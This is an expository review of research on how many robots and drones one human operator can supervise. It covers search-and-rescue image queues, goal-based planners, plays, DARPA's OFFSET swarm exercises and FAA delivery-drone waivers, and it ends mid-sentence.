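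A very similar experiment suggests that the queue itself did not cause the problem. Chien and colleagues also compared live video with an image queue, with 30 people each supervising 12 self-driving robots, but they mention no target recognition. The queue cut false marks from 2.3 to 1.2 per session and missed victims from 9.3 to 7.5. Brooks and colleagues found no significant difference in false marks between live video and the queue across all operators. The boxes may have cancelled out an improvement from the queue.

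### How far the limit moved

Sycara and Lewis explain the shift from driving to looking by how the operator's work grows with the number of robots. An operator can draw a search area on the map with one action, whether ten robots search it or a hundred. Setting waypoints takes separate work for every robot, and so does identifying victims. An automatic planner removes the separate work of driving, but each extra robot still adds its own pictures. (Some tasks grow even faster. When two robots push a box, each push can create new work for the other robot, and the group found that steering just two of them took all of an operator's attention.)

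The image queue reduced takeovers from 16 to about one for operators with self-driving robots, but they did not find more victims. They should have found more if vehicle handling had still been the limit. The result fits the explanation that looking for victims was the limit, although scrolling through the queue may have used up some of the time that operators saved on driving.

Sycara (2011) concludes in *Network centric control for multirobot teams in urban search and rescue* that people's ability to recognise things in pictures is often more important to a mission than their ability to command vehicles, so the operator should be able to search the team's pictures regardless of which robot took them.

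Automating the driving only partly shifted the limit from driving to spotting. Waypoint operators were already missing about a third of the victims in the areas they had explored, and operators with self-driving robots still lost time working out where those robots were. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, with 12 robots per person, automating the driving brought a clear gain, and most of the remaining losses came from victims who appeared on camera but whom nobody marked.

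The experiments also don't show how many self-driving robots one operator can supervise. In the full task, the group tested 4, 8 and 12 robots and found the point where performance fell. Once the robots drove themselves, each operator had 12 or shared 24 with another operator, so the results don't show whether six per operator would have produced as many finds or whether 20 would have produced more. The three main experiments also didn't vary the number of victims while keeping the number of robots fixed, so they can't separate the work of watching another camera from the work of dealing with another find.

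The target recognition is the part of these results most likely to be out of date. Software that learns from examples what people look like has long outperformed a detector that counts coloured pixels, and the false alarms in this experiment came from a setting the researchers chose. Better recognition would produce fewer false boxes and a better-ordered queue, but it would not by itself stop an operator from marking the same victim twice. To prevent that, Brooks and colleagues propose that the software keep track of the operator's marks and compare them with its own detections.

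They also propose adding operators to whichever task needs them. Because stored pictures don't tie an operator to a particular robot, a team could work like a call centre, with some operators freeing stuck robots and others going through the queue of pictures. If the robots rarely need help, most operators would be looking at pictures, and a team that bought more robots would have to hire more operators or leave some pictures unseen.

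## Setting goals for a planner instead of routes for vehicles

The self-driving robots in the rescue experiments chose their own paths, and an operator who wanted a robot somewhere else had to take over its steering. Under goal-based control, the operator can direct the vehicles by setting tasks, such as searching a valley or tracking a truck, instead of steering them.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested such a system at MIT. One operator supervised four simulated vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The mission was to find moving targets, track those that were hostile or unknown, and destroy the hostile ones.

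### From a goal to a route

A goal passes through five steps before a vehicle acts on it:

1. The operator adds a task. To order a search, the operator clicks on an area of the map and sets a priority and a time window. When a vehicle finds a target, the operator labels it hostile, unknown or friendly and gives it a priority. The software then creates tasks to track it and, if it is hostile, to attack it.
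2. A planner at the operator's station works out which tasks the vehicles can fit in, and proposes a schedule.
3. The operator accepts the schedule, keeps the old one, or changes the new one by dragging in a task that the planner left out. The planner then recalculates. If there isn't enough time or fuel, or if more important tasks are in the way, the task pops back out.
4. The approved tasks go to the vehicles, which divide them up by auction.
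5. Each vehicle plans its own route.

In the auction, each vehicle bids the value a task would add to its own plan. Suppose a harbour search would raise the value of the boat's plan from 20 points to 24 and the aircraft's from 30 to 37. The boat bids 4, the aircraft bids 7, and the aircraft gets the search. The vehicles repeat the bidding until no two of them claim the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, planning takes less than a second. If any vehicle could do any task, there would be 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways to assign them, which is too many for a person to compare.

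A vehicle with time to spare before its next task can search on its own. It uses a map divided into cells, each with a probability *p* of containing an undiscovered target. When the vehicle sees a fraction *f* of a cell, the probability falls to *p* × (1 − *f*). If *p* is 0.4 and the vehicle sees half the cell, *p* becomes 0.2. The software also spreads the probability between neighbouring cells over time, because targets move.

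The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so each vehicle plans only four waypoints ahead. It may therefore keep searching nearby ground while a more promising area further away goes unsearched. The operator can correct this by ordering a search of that area.

### What is left for the operator

| Work | Who does it in the MIT system |
|---|---|
| Planning routes and avoiding obstacles | The vehicles |
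| Deciding which vehicle does which task | The vehicles |
| Watching fuel and returning to refuel | The vehicles |
| Deciding when to check on a known target again | The vehicles |
| Deciding where to search | The vehicles nearby, the operator further afield |
| Deciding which tasks go into the plan | The planner proposes and the operator approves |
| Identifying targets | The operator |
| Approving an attack | The operator |

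An operator who sets goals for a planner does almost none of the vehicle handling, but can't assign a task to a particular vehicle, even if the choice seems obvious. Identifying targets and approving attacks take as much work as they did when the operator set routes.

An operator who sets goals for a planner has a new task, which is to judge the plans it produces. An operator who has drawn a route knows why it goes where it does. With the planner, the operator sees only a summary of each plan, showing how much ground it would cover and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it would complete. More colour in the summary means a better plan by the planner's scoring. The operator has to decide whether the plan is bad for a reason the scoring ignores.

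### What guidance added

Thirty-one people each completed three ten-minute sessions. A light and a sound prompted them to look at a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. (The planner could usually find a slightly better schedule every ten seconds or so, but the researchers held most of them back.)

Only nine of the 31 operators reliably followed the prompts. They changed about 30% of the schedules they saw and performed significantly better than the other 22. Cummings and colleagues compared them with a single "perfectly obedient" operator, who completed 27 sessions, accepted every schedule at once, and never ordered an extra search. This operator's results show roughly what the planner achieves without guidance.

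| Measure | The nine operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that known targets stayed tracked | No measurable improvement on the planner's 79–99% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

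Human guidance helped with finding targets but not with tracking them. Cummings and colleagues think people were better than the planner at judging where to search and when to revisit an area. Tracking a known target depends on fast calculation, which the planner already did well.

At 120 seconds, the obedient operator's vehicles covered about as much ground as the others, possibly as a side effect of management by consent. New tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next approval, which probably left the vehicles more time to search.

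The 50% figure is a best case because it comes from the third of the participants who worked well with the planner. The figure for all 31 would be lower. It also measures how much an operator adds to the planner. None of the operators set waypoints, so the experiment doesn't show how much the planner helps an operator or how much better it is to set goals than routes.

The nine operators were busy 44% of the time, well below the 70% at which performance had dropped in other experiments. This includes time spent labelling targets, ordering searches, approving attacks, answering messages and reviewing schedules, but not watching the screen. The result suggests that a good operator had time for more than four vehicles, though nobody in the experiment supervised more than four.

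### Replanning too often

Even good operators could do worse if they looked at too many plans. When prompted every 30 seconds, or about 20 times per session, the nine operators searched less ground and found fewer targets than when prompted every 120 seconds. They did as well with prompts every 45 seconds as with prompts every 120.

Some of the others made matters worse by ignoring the prompts and replanning when they liked. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) links this kind of rapid replanning with higher operator workload and worse vehicle performance in its analysis of the whole group.

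The replanning may not have caused the poor performance, since an operator whose mission is going badly has more reason to keep changing the plan. The groups also differed in other ways. Operators with video game experience cooperated more with the planner, and those with a low opinion of uncrewed aircraft tended to do worse.

In a later experiment, operators could set the rate of the replanning prompts themselves. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, report that most did, and that they favoured particular intervals whatever rate they had started with. More replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking, so the best rate depends on whether destroying targets or tracking matters more to the mission.

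### Repairing a plan made by software

The planner in these experiments scored schedules with a fixed formula that rewarded completing tasks, especially important ones, and penalised time lost between them. If orders changed during a mission, the formula stayed the same, and the operator had to correct the schedules one at a time.

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let some operators change the formula instead. Thirty people each supervised the same mix of four vehicles in two 20-minute missions. Ten had a fixed formula, ten could select one of five priorities at a time, and ten could select any combination. The priorities were covering ground, carrying out the operator's own search orders, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A selected priority had a weight of 1 and an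 unselected one had a weight of 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 unless selected.

None of this made a significant difference to the area searched or to the number of targets found, tracked and destroyed over the whole mission. But operators who could combine priorities were better than the fixed-formula group at correcting a target's label when new intelligence arrived. They also answered more questions about the mission correctly, although that difference was only marginally significant. The extra control did not make them measurably busier.

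Operators limited to one priority changed the formula 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 times for those who could combine priorities. When their only urgent order was to find targets, the operators limited to one priority found more than either of the other groups. But three of the ten destroyed a hostile target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues suspect that having to make so many changes gave them more chances to make a mistake.

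Several people had trouble understanding the planner, whichever version they used. One could not see why it left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. Another, who could combine priorities, wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

Leaving those vehicles idle may have been correct. A vehicle might have needed its fuel for a more important task, or been unable to reach the target in time. But the operator could not see the reason, and about 45 minutes of training explained little about how the planner worked. Operators who don't understand a schedule can accept it on trust, reject it, or keep testing alternatives until one looks sensible, which takes time even when the original schedule was good.

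### Calling a play

A planner can combine tasks in ways nobody has thought of, so its schedules can be hard to follow. A *play* is more predictable because it is a named routine that the vehicles carry out together, like a play in team sports. The operator picks one from a set and says where to use it.

People sometimes invent something similar when they are overloaded. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) asked 23 people to guide three simulated robots to goals that kept appearing in new places. The researchers calculated how long the task should take, expecting people to attend to one robot after another. In the most complicated surroundings, people who had to closely steer at least two of the robots finished faster than predicted. They had spread the robots out and sent whichever one was near a goal, ignoring goals far from any robot. Goodrich and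 colleagues call this a "zone defense".

NASA, the U.S. Air Force and Israeli researchers tested ready-made plays in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018). Each of six pairs of operators shared either three or five simulated aircraft. One person in each pair watched a building entrance in a town, and the other watched a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, and attack any military vehicle on which a gun appeared. Before attacking, they had to confirm the target with a second aircraft's camera.

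Each pair worked in three ways:

- By hand, they set waypoints and pointed each camera themselves.
- With camera tools, they could also see where every aircraft was looking, keep the same area in view as an aircraft moved, and link cameras so that they pointed at the same spot.
- With plays, they could tell aircraft to watch a place, patrol a road or prepare an attack. The attack play locked the cameras on a target and readied the laser and the missile, but the operator still had to fire.

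| Measure | By hand | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the town | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays halved the time an attack took in the town, probably because they helped the second camera find the right vehicle among the buildings and traffic. On the open road, plays made no significant difference to attack time. Operators also marked more civilian vehicles when using plays than when working by hand.

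Fern and colleagues conclude that plays gave the best performance overall, but the overall score was not significantly higher than the score for working by hand. The score doesn't include speed, which was the plays' clearest advantage. Operators rated their workload near the middle of the scale in every condition. The experiment had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. All were young men who played video games for at least ten hours a week.

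The camera tools sped up attacks in the town just as much, yet operators who used them attacked far fewer of the right vehicles. Fern and colleagues think the operators had to work out for themselves when a tool would help, whereas each play matched one of their jobs. That match is also the weakness of plays, because a designer has to anticipate the job, and if the mission changes often, a small set of plays may contain nothing suitable.

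### Larger stations and real vehicles

The U.S. Air Force's research laboratory led a project called IMPACT, which combined plays and planners in one control station. A single operator used it to defend a simulated military base with about a dozen air, ground and sea vehicles. According to *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017), the operator directed the vehicles by calling plays, and the software assigned vehicles, planned their routes and recommended courses of action. This overview describes the evaluation as favourable.

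IMPACT is better evidence that such a station can work than that one person can supervise twelve vehicles. Whether one person can do so depends on what counts as a successful defence. The station also combined several new kinds of software and display, so praise for it as a whole does not show how much the plays contributed.

Simulators also leave out some of the work of handling vehicles. The MIT planner assumed that vehicles would keep working and carry out their tasks as planned. In *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings took a similar scheduling system outdoors with several real vehicles and examined how vehicle failures and an uncertain environment affected it. When a vehicle fails, somebody has to notice. A planner can reassign its unfinished tasks to the other vehicles in seconds, but the operator then has to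 judge another unfamiliar schedule.

Operators can also be slow to notice that a robot needs attention. In another of Goodrich and colleagues' experiments, 16 people solved arithmetic problems while guiding a robot through a maze. They took longer to notice that the robot had stopped when it followed waypoints than when they drove it by hand, but an alarm removed the difference.

### Goals in ordinary words

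Operators can easily show where to search by clicking on a map, but it is hard to express a rule like "don't leave the convoy uncovered while you look at the bridge" that way. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes an Air Force tool that let operators write such rules in English. The tool converted each rule into temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must happen always, never, or before something else. A separate program called a model checker could then test whether the vehicles' assignments and routes obeyed the rules.

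A program that checks plans against written rules gives the operator some help in judging a plan made by software. For example, if an aircraft must inspect a bridge before a convoy reaches it, the program can find a violation that a person might miss in a crowded schedule. It can't find violations of rules that nobody wrote down, so the operator still has to think of everything that matters.

An AI language model can accept much freer wording than a tool built on fixed patterns, which should make giving orders quicker. But besides checking that the plan carries out the order, the operator must also check that the model interpreted the order correctly. "Keep an eye on the bridge" could mean one look every ten minutes or an aircraft overhead all day, and either interpretation would produce a valid schedule. Measuring only how fast operators give orders would therefore overstate the benefit.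 A useful experiment would also count misinterpreted orders and measure the time spent finding them.

### Does the number of vehicles stop mattering?

A list of tasks should take as long to write for 40 vehicles as for four, so goal-based control might make the operator's workload independent of the number of vehicles. The MIT experiments can't test this, because every participant had four vehicles.

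Fern and colleagues did vary the number, and operators rated their workload no higher with five aircraft than with three. But this was also true when they worked by hand, so plays can't explain it. A more likely explanation is that operators had the same number of vehicles to mark, track and attack in both cases. The extra aircraft gave them more cameras for the same work, and their overall score rose from 55% with three aircraft to 62% with five.

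Experiments with experienced military operators show that the number of aircraft one person can supervise depends heavily on the kind of work. Porat and colleagues first redesigned the health monitoring so that the readings of every aircraft appeared at once, with warnings beside the abnormal ones. Checking an aircraft then took two minutes on average, whether the operator had five or ten. With further improvements, one operator could supervise up to 15. When the same kind of operator also had to manage the mission and the cameras, the limit was three. These operators were not using a goal-based planner, but even with one they would still have had to look at the camera pictures themselves.

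Mobility Engineering Tech's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how U.S. Navy researchers modelled the problem by counting tasks instead of vehicles. In the scenario, one operator protects an oil platform with uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. The operator sends a boat to an unknown contact, looks at the boat's picture to decide whether the contact is an enemy and, if it is, sends a submarine and orders the attack. The operator also steers vehicles away from hazards. In the model, each of these tasks waits in a queue until the operator is free.

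Of the operator's tasks, only steering around hazards depends directly on the number of vehicles. A planner could take over that task and also choose which boat and submarine to use. The operator would still have to look at the pictures, as with the self-driving robots, and more boats could bring them in faster.

An invented example shows when the number of vehicles matters. Suppose an operator spends two minutes in every ten setting goals and reviewing plans, however many vehicles there are. Each vehicle finds one object every ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to identify it.

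| Vehicles | Goals and plans | Identifying finds | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 min | 2 min | 40% |
| 10 | 2 min | 5 min | 70% |
| 16 | 2 min | 8 min | 100% |

If each extra vehicle finds new objects for the operator to identify, workload rises with every vehicle, even though none of them needs any handling. If only six objects turn up in ten minutes, however many vehicles are looking, identifying them takes the operator three minutes with either six vehicles or 60. Workload is then independent of the number of vehicles, but only because the extra vehicles find nothing new.

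## Directing a swarm of a hundred or more vehicles

The MIT operators set goals for four vehicles. From 2017 to 2021, the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran field exercises with far larger groups. Its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme aimed to let a small infantry unit use a swarm of air and ground robots in a city. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a complete system. At the last exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the teams had more than 300 vehicles between them, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021).

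Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They were on the Raytheon team and measured the workload of the two people who took turns directing its swarm. Whether the answer holds depends on how many vehicles were actually working, what other people did, and how hard it was to recognise a target.

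### One command for several vehicles

The Raytheon team had 139 small drones and 44 wheeled robots, which cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The person directing them, the *swarm commander*, sat or stood in a building out of sight of the swarm. A virtual-reality headset showed the town as a model on a table, with a symbol for each vehicle.

The commander gave most orders as *tactics*, ready-made routines much like plays. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe the most common one, inspecting a building:

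1. The commander selects a building and chooses the tactic from a menu.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, picks the nearest free drones with the right cameras. Four look forward, to inspect the walls, and one looks down, to inspect the roof.
3. Each drone climbs to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres and plans its own route around the others.
4. At the building, the drones looking at the walls descend, often to within a few metres of the ground, and search for coded tags that represent people and objects.
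5. The drones fly back to where they took off and land.

The commander could also choose the vehicles individually. For bigger operations, the team wrote a mission plan in advance that grouped many tactics into phases, and the commander started each phase, or part of one, with a single signal.

The vehicles then made many decisions without the commander. If one blocked another's path, they tried to plan a way around. A drone with a low battery could call for another to take over its task. At the third exercise, researchers tried another tactic, which let robots divide up an area. The commander marked the places that mattered most, and each robot kept adjusting its path so that the swarm as a whole spent time in each place in proportion to its importance. Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues (2020), in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control*, expected this to spare the operator from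 managing each robot, but had not yet tested how it affected their workload.

This is mission-level automation in that software coordinated the vehicles and the commander directed groups of them. The software adapted the plan only in small ways, such as replacing a drone or changing a route. One commander said there was no real way to amend a mission plan once it was running. When the swarm found something unexpected, the commander had to respond with new tactics.

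Northrop Grumman's system worked similarly, though its operator gave commands by drawing gestures on a map. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) explain that each tactic breaks down into simpler actions for individual robots. To scan an area from above, for example, the software divides it into regions and gives several drones their destinations. They report that one user controlled 174 vehicles at Fort Campbell, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

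### How many vehicles were working

On 16 November, DARPA invited visitors to watch, and the Raytheon team tried to get as many vehicles moving as it could. It set out 91 real vehicles, including 81 drones. In the first 35 minutes, the commander sent out 74, many of them more than once. The team later added 30 simulated vehicles, which looked almost the same as the real ones in the headset, and the total for the shift reached 103.

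That total of 103 counts every vehicle that set off at least once. Brown and Adams also report 74 real vehicles for the shift, so about 29 were simulated and 17 real vehicles never left the launch area.

Far fewer than 103 drones were active for most of the shift. A drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and many drones had to turn back sooner because tags representing enemies and bombs could "neutralise" them by radio. A neutralised vehicle had to abandon its task until a medic revived it. By 15 minutes into the shift, most drones had returned because they had finished, run low on power or met an enemy.

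No single commander had 100 real vehicles working at once. On most shifts the team had fewer than 100 to send out, and on 17 November, when it planned to use 118, network failures kept nearly all of them on the ground. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* nevertheless presents the claim in its title as settled. In an interview for the university's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that the team deployed over a hundred vehicles "simultaneously".

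The commander that day had more than 100 vehicles under orders at once, all of them simulated. Simulated vehicles always carried out their orders and never blocked each other. The team's largest shift came a day later, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles. Two commanders divided the area and sent out 110 of the 190.

An operator's capacity is the number of vehicles they can supervise while meeting a standard for the mission, so even a firm count of vehicles would not establish it. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but they don't report what share of the tags the swarm found or how long it took to secure a target. They also did not repeat the same mission with different numbers of vehicles, so we can't tell whether 50 would have done as well.

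### Estimating workload from heartbeat and voice

Adams and colleagues measured workload instead. Their method divides it into thinking, seeing, hearing, speaking and physical effort. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture. A microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table recorded noise.

Every five seconds, software calculated features of the last 30 seconds of these signals, such as their average and whether they were rising or falling. Neural networks turned the features into a score for each part of the operator's workload that the sensors covered. The software combined these scores into a total, scaled from 0 to 100. A total of 60 or more counted as overload.

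Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1%) reached that level, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

The estimates have several weaknesses:

- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the same typical value for seeing went into every estimate. A commander searching the display for a lost drone got no higher score for it than one waiting for the network to restart.
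- The noise meter kept failing. In the five shifts where it worked at all, it gave only 22% of the readings it should have, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values from a similar range.
- Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software can mistake for physical effort. During the longest overload on 16 November, the score for physical effort was higher than those for thinking, hearing and speaking, although the commander was not doing anything strenuous.
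- The neural networks had learned from people supervising a single simulated aircraft.

These errors work in both directions, so the true share could be higher or lower than 3.1%. The commanders' own ratings don't show which. They averaged 33 on a similar scale, compared with 47 for the estimates, and of the twelve shifts, the one with the highest average estimate also had the lowest average rating.

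A newer version of the method also measures visual workload. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used an eye tracker to record pupil size, blinks and eye movements, along with sensors for arm and hand activity. The test was a simulated supervision task, so the method has not yet measured the visual workload of swarm commanders in the field.

### What overloaded the commanders

If the number of vehicles had determined workload, the biggest swarms should have overloaded operators the most. The table shows eight of the twelve shifts.

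| Shift | Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov, 13:00 | First | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11 Nov, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11 Nov, 16:30 | Second | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 13 Nov | First | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16 Nov | Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 Nov, 12:00 | Second | Up to 118 real or 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 Nov, 10:00 | Second | 27 real | 2.3% |
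| 18 Nov, 13:30 | Both | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (first commander only) |

The worst shift had only 26 vehicles, all simulated, and took place in a hotel conference room because of rain. It was also the one shift on which the ratings and estimates disagreed, so the 9.5% may be a measurement error. Either way, the table shows no steady rise in overload as the number of vehicles increases. The missions, people and equipment failures also changed between shifts, so the table can't prove that the number of vehicles makes no difference.

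The commander's task at the time explains more of the workload. Starting a mission plan took little effort, even when it launched dozens of vehicles. Workload rose when the commander had to prepare tactics by hand, especially when that meant choosing individual vehicles.

On 16 November, the highest estimate came seven minutes into the shift, while the commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck above the launch area and whether returning drones had finished their tasks or been put out of action. The longest overload that day came while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

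The record of four minutes and 15 seconds occurred on 17 November, while the commander was trying to issue tactics through a failing system. Half an hour later, when the system was working and more than 100 simulated vehicles were under orders, the commander's workload rose but mostly stayed in the normal range.

These peaks came from vehicle handling, most of which the automation had removed, but the rest came in bursts when something failed. One commander recalled feeling "red lined" on a shift when the dispatcher could not be trusted to keep real and simulated vehicles apart. The commander had to pick out simulated drones one at a time, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger staff nearby.

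A large swarm also creates handling work that a single drone doesn't. The drones' satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, and they all left from the same small area. Blocked drones had to hover while they looked for another route, which used up their batteries. They could often resolve these blockages themselves, but with visitors watching, the commander stepped in early, telling some to move a little and others to stop.

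Better planning could prevent some of this. Brown and Adams simulated 800 launches at Fort Campbell and found that drones spent less time blocked when they took off in three waves than when they took off in six or all together. Parking the drones four or five metres apart instead of two also helped.

### When the swarm changes size

On 16 November, the number of active vehicles jumped at the start, fell sharply within 15 minutes, and rose again after staff changed the batteries. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes like these affect an operator beyond the effect of swarm size alone.

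Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a screen. Partway through each clip, one drone disappeared. The viewer then reported its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, swarm size ranged from 4 to 20 drones and changed by at most two between clips. In the second, it ranged from 8 to 24 and changed by up to 16.

After small changes in swarm size, people were about as accurate as when the size had stayed the same, but their workload ratings depended on whether the swarm had grown or shrunk. A swarm of ten tended to feel harder to someone who had just watched twelve than to someone who had just watched eight. Hunt and colleagues suggest that some of the effort from the larger swarm carries over.

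After jumps of eight or more, this difference in workload disappeared, and accuracy now tended to fall when the swarm grew and improve when it shrank. Hunt and colleagues think that a large change makes people start afresh, and they count the result as support for their third hypothesis. But as first stated, that hypothesis predicted that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and the opposite happened. They therefore arrived at the "fresh start" explanation after seeing the results, and it needs its own test.

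The drop in accuracy after a large increase is probably the most useful finding for a real commander, because a mission plan can launch dozens of vehicles at once. But the task was narrow. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag a missing drone, and that operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

### The people around the commander

At Fort Campbell, the Raytheon commander was the only person sending orders to the swarm, but several others kept it running. Staff laid out the vehicles, watched for safety hazards and changed the batteries. Someone else set up the dispatcher. When enough drones were out of action, a person walked through the launch area with a radio device to revive them.

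Some of the help went beyond maintenance. A team member told the commander which mission plan to start and which tactics to issue, including which building to inspect. So the commander didn't always decide what the swarm should do next, the central decision in the mission management loop. Both commanders also said that talking to colleagues added to their workload.

Northrop Grumman's team explicitly divided the work into roles. The swarm commander set the objectives and planned the mission, and a separate swarm operator turned the plan into tactics. A "health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of the robots, and could fix problems remotely. A field officer and support staff looked after the vehicles on the ground. Taranta and colleagues say each role matched what they had found one person could handle without becoming overloaded.

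The figure of 174 vehicles per person counts only the operator. With one commander, one operator and one health engineer, it would be 58, excluding field staff. Taranta and colleagues expect better hardware to reduce the need for field support, but that would not combine those three jobs.

The two people in charge of the Raytheon swarm had also helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017, and used the headset display for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do, and a newly trained soldier might find the same failures much harder to diagnose.

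### Tags in place of targets

The swarm searched for AprilTags, printed square patterns that a camera can read much like a QR code. When a drone read a tag, software looked up its ID number to find what the tag represented. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), which describes a planning display for the programme, lists a medic, a civilian and a building among the possible meanings. The commander's headset showed an enemy as a symbol inside a ring that marked how close a vehicle could safely go.

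The exercise therefore removed most of the identification task. The commander didn't have to search camera images, decide whether a person was armed, or reject false alarms. In the rescue experiments, operators with 12 self-driving robots missed about half the victims that appeared on camera. At Fort Campbell, a drone could miss a tag, but nobody had to identify a tag once a drone had read it.

The commander also still had to decide where to send vehicles next based on what had been found, unless a colleague had already decided. Some targets required several vehicles with different equipment to arrive together, and moving ground robots into exactly the right position was slow.

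The tags let the teams concentrate on building a large swarm, but Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects could increase the commander's workload. They also expect that even a few video feeds would add work. The Raytheon team had tried live video at earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor, the network could carry little of it, and vehicles often lost contact.

If 60 drones each found one doubtful object every ten minutes, and the commander needed 15 seconds for each picture, it would take 15 minutes to look at the pictures from each ten-minute period. To keep up, the commander would need software that could settle most of the doubtful cases, or other people to look at the pictures.

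## Delivery drones: supervision with no target to identify

Delivery drones fly planned routes to known addresses. The pilot supervising them watches for problems and, unlike a swarm commander, doesn't have to study pictures of uncertain objects. If looking for targets limited how many vehicles operators could handle in the search experiments, one person should be able to supervise many more delivery drones. U.S. regulators have approved up to 100 per pilot, but under conditions that make the number less impressive than it sounds.

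### What the rules allow

Section 107.35 of the U.S. federal aviation regulations bars anyone without a waiver from working the controls, serving as pilot in command or acting as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations. Most commercial drones also need a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

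The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants these exceptions company by company. A *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) issued in May let one pilot at Wing, a drone delivery company, operate 50 drones. Wing's next *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), issued in September, raised the number to 100. Zipline, another delivery company, received a *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for ten. Hylio, which makes farm drones, received a *Grant of Exemption* (2024) after asking to fly three at once.

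| Company | In force | Drones per pilot | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | May–August 2025 | 50 | Only over ground closed to outsiders |
| Wing | September 2025–September 2029 | 100 | Observers watch the air for two miles around each drone; no paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight |
| Zipline | November 2025–July 2027 | 10 | Observers, as for Wing; ground closed to outsiders; no paid deliveries |
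| Hylio | From 2024 | 3 | Drones over 55 pounds; no observer |

None of these numbers comes from measuring how many drones a person can supervise. The FAA approved Wing's 100 because the company had "established adequate mitigations" for the risks, including backup flight controls and a separate system on each drone that can end its flight safely. The approval covers the whole operation, which includes observers as well as the pilot. The number of drones per person is therefore lower than the number per pilot, perhaps much lower if the drones are spread over a city.

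The waivers also don't cover carrying customers' packages for money beyond the pilot's sight, which needs other permissions. Amazon, for example, has an air carrier certificate and a special exemption, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* on its Florida deliveries. Wing's Mark Blanks writes that the company's pilots oversee many flights at once across entire service areas, but he gives no number. We therefore can't assume that a Wing pilot supervises 100 paid deliveries at once.

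In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule that would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026. The legal deadline was 7 December. Until the rule takes effect, companies depend on waivers and exemptions for these flights.

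According to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the proposal gives the job to a supervisor who makes sure that the automation is working, rather than to a pilot in the usual sense.

### A shift in the control room

Wing's pilots work in offices in Palo Alto and near Dallas, and may be responsible for flights in Texas or Virginia. Blanks, in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, compares the place to an air traffic control centre. An ordinary delivery goes like this:

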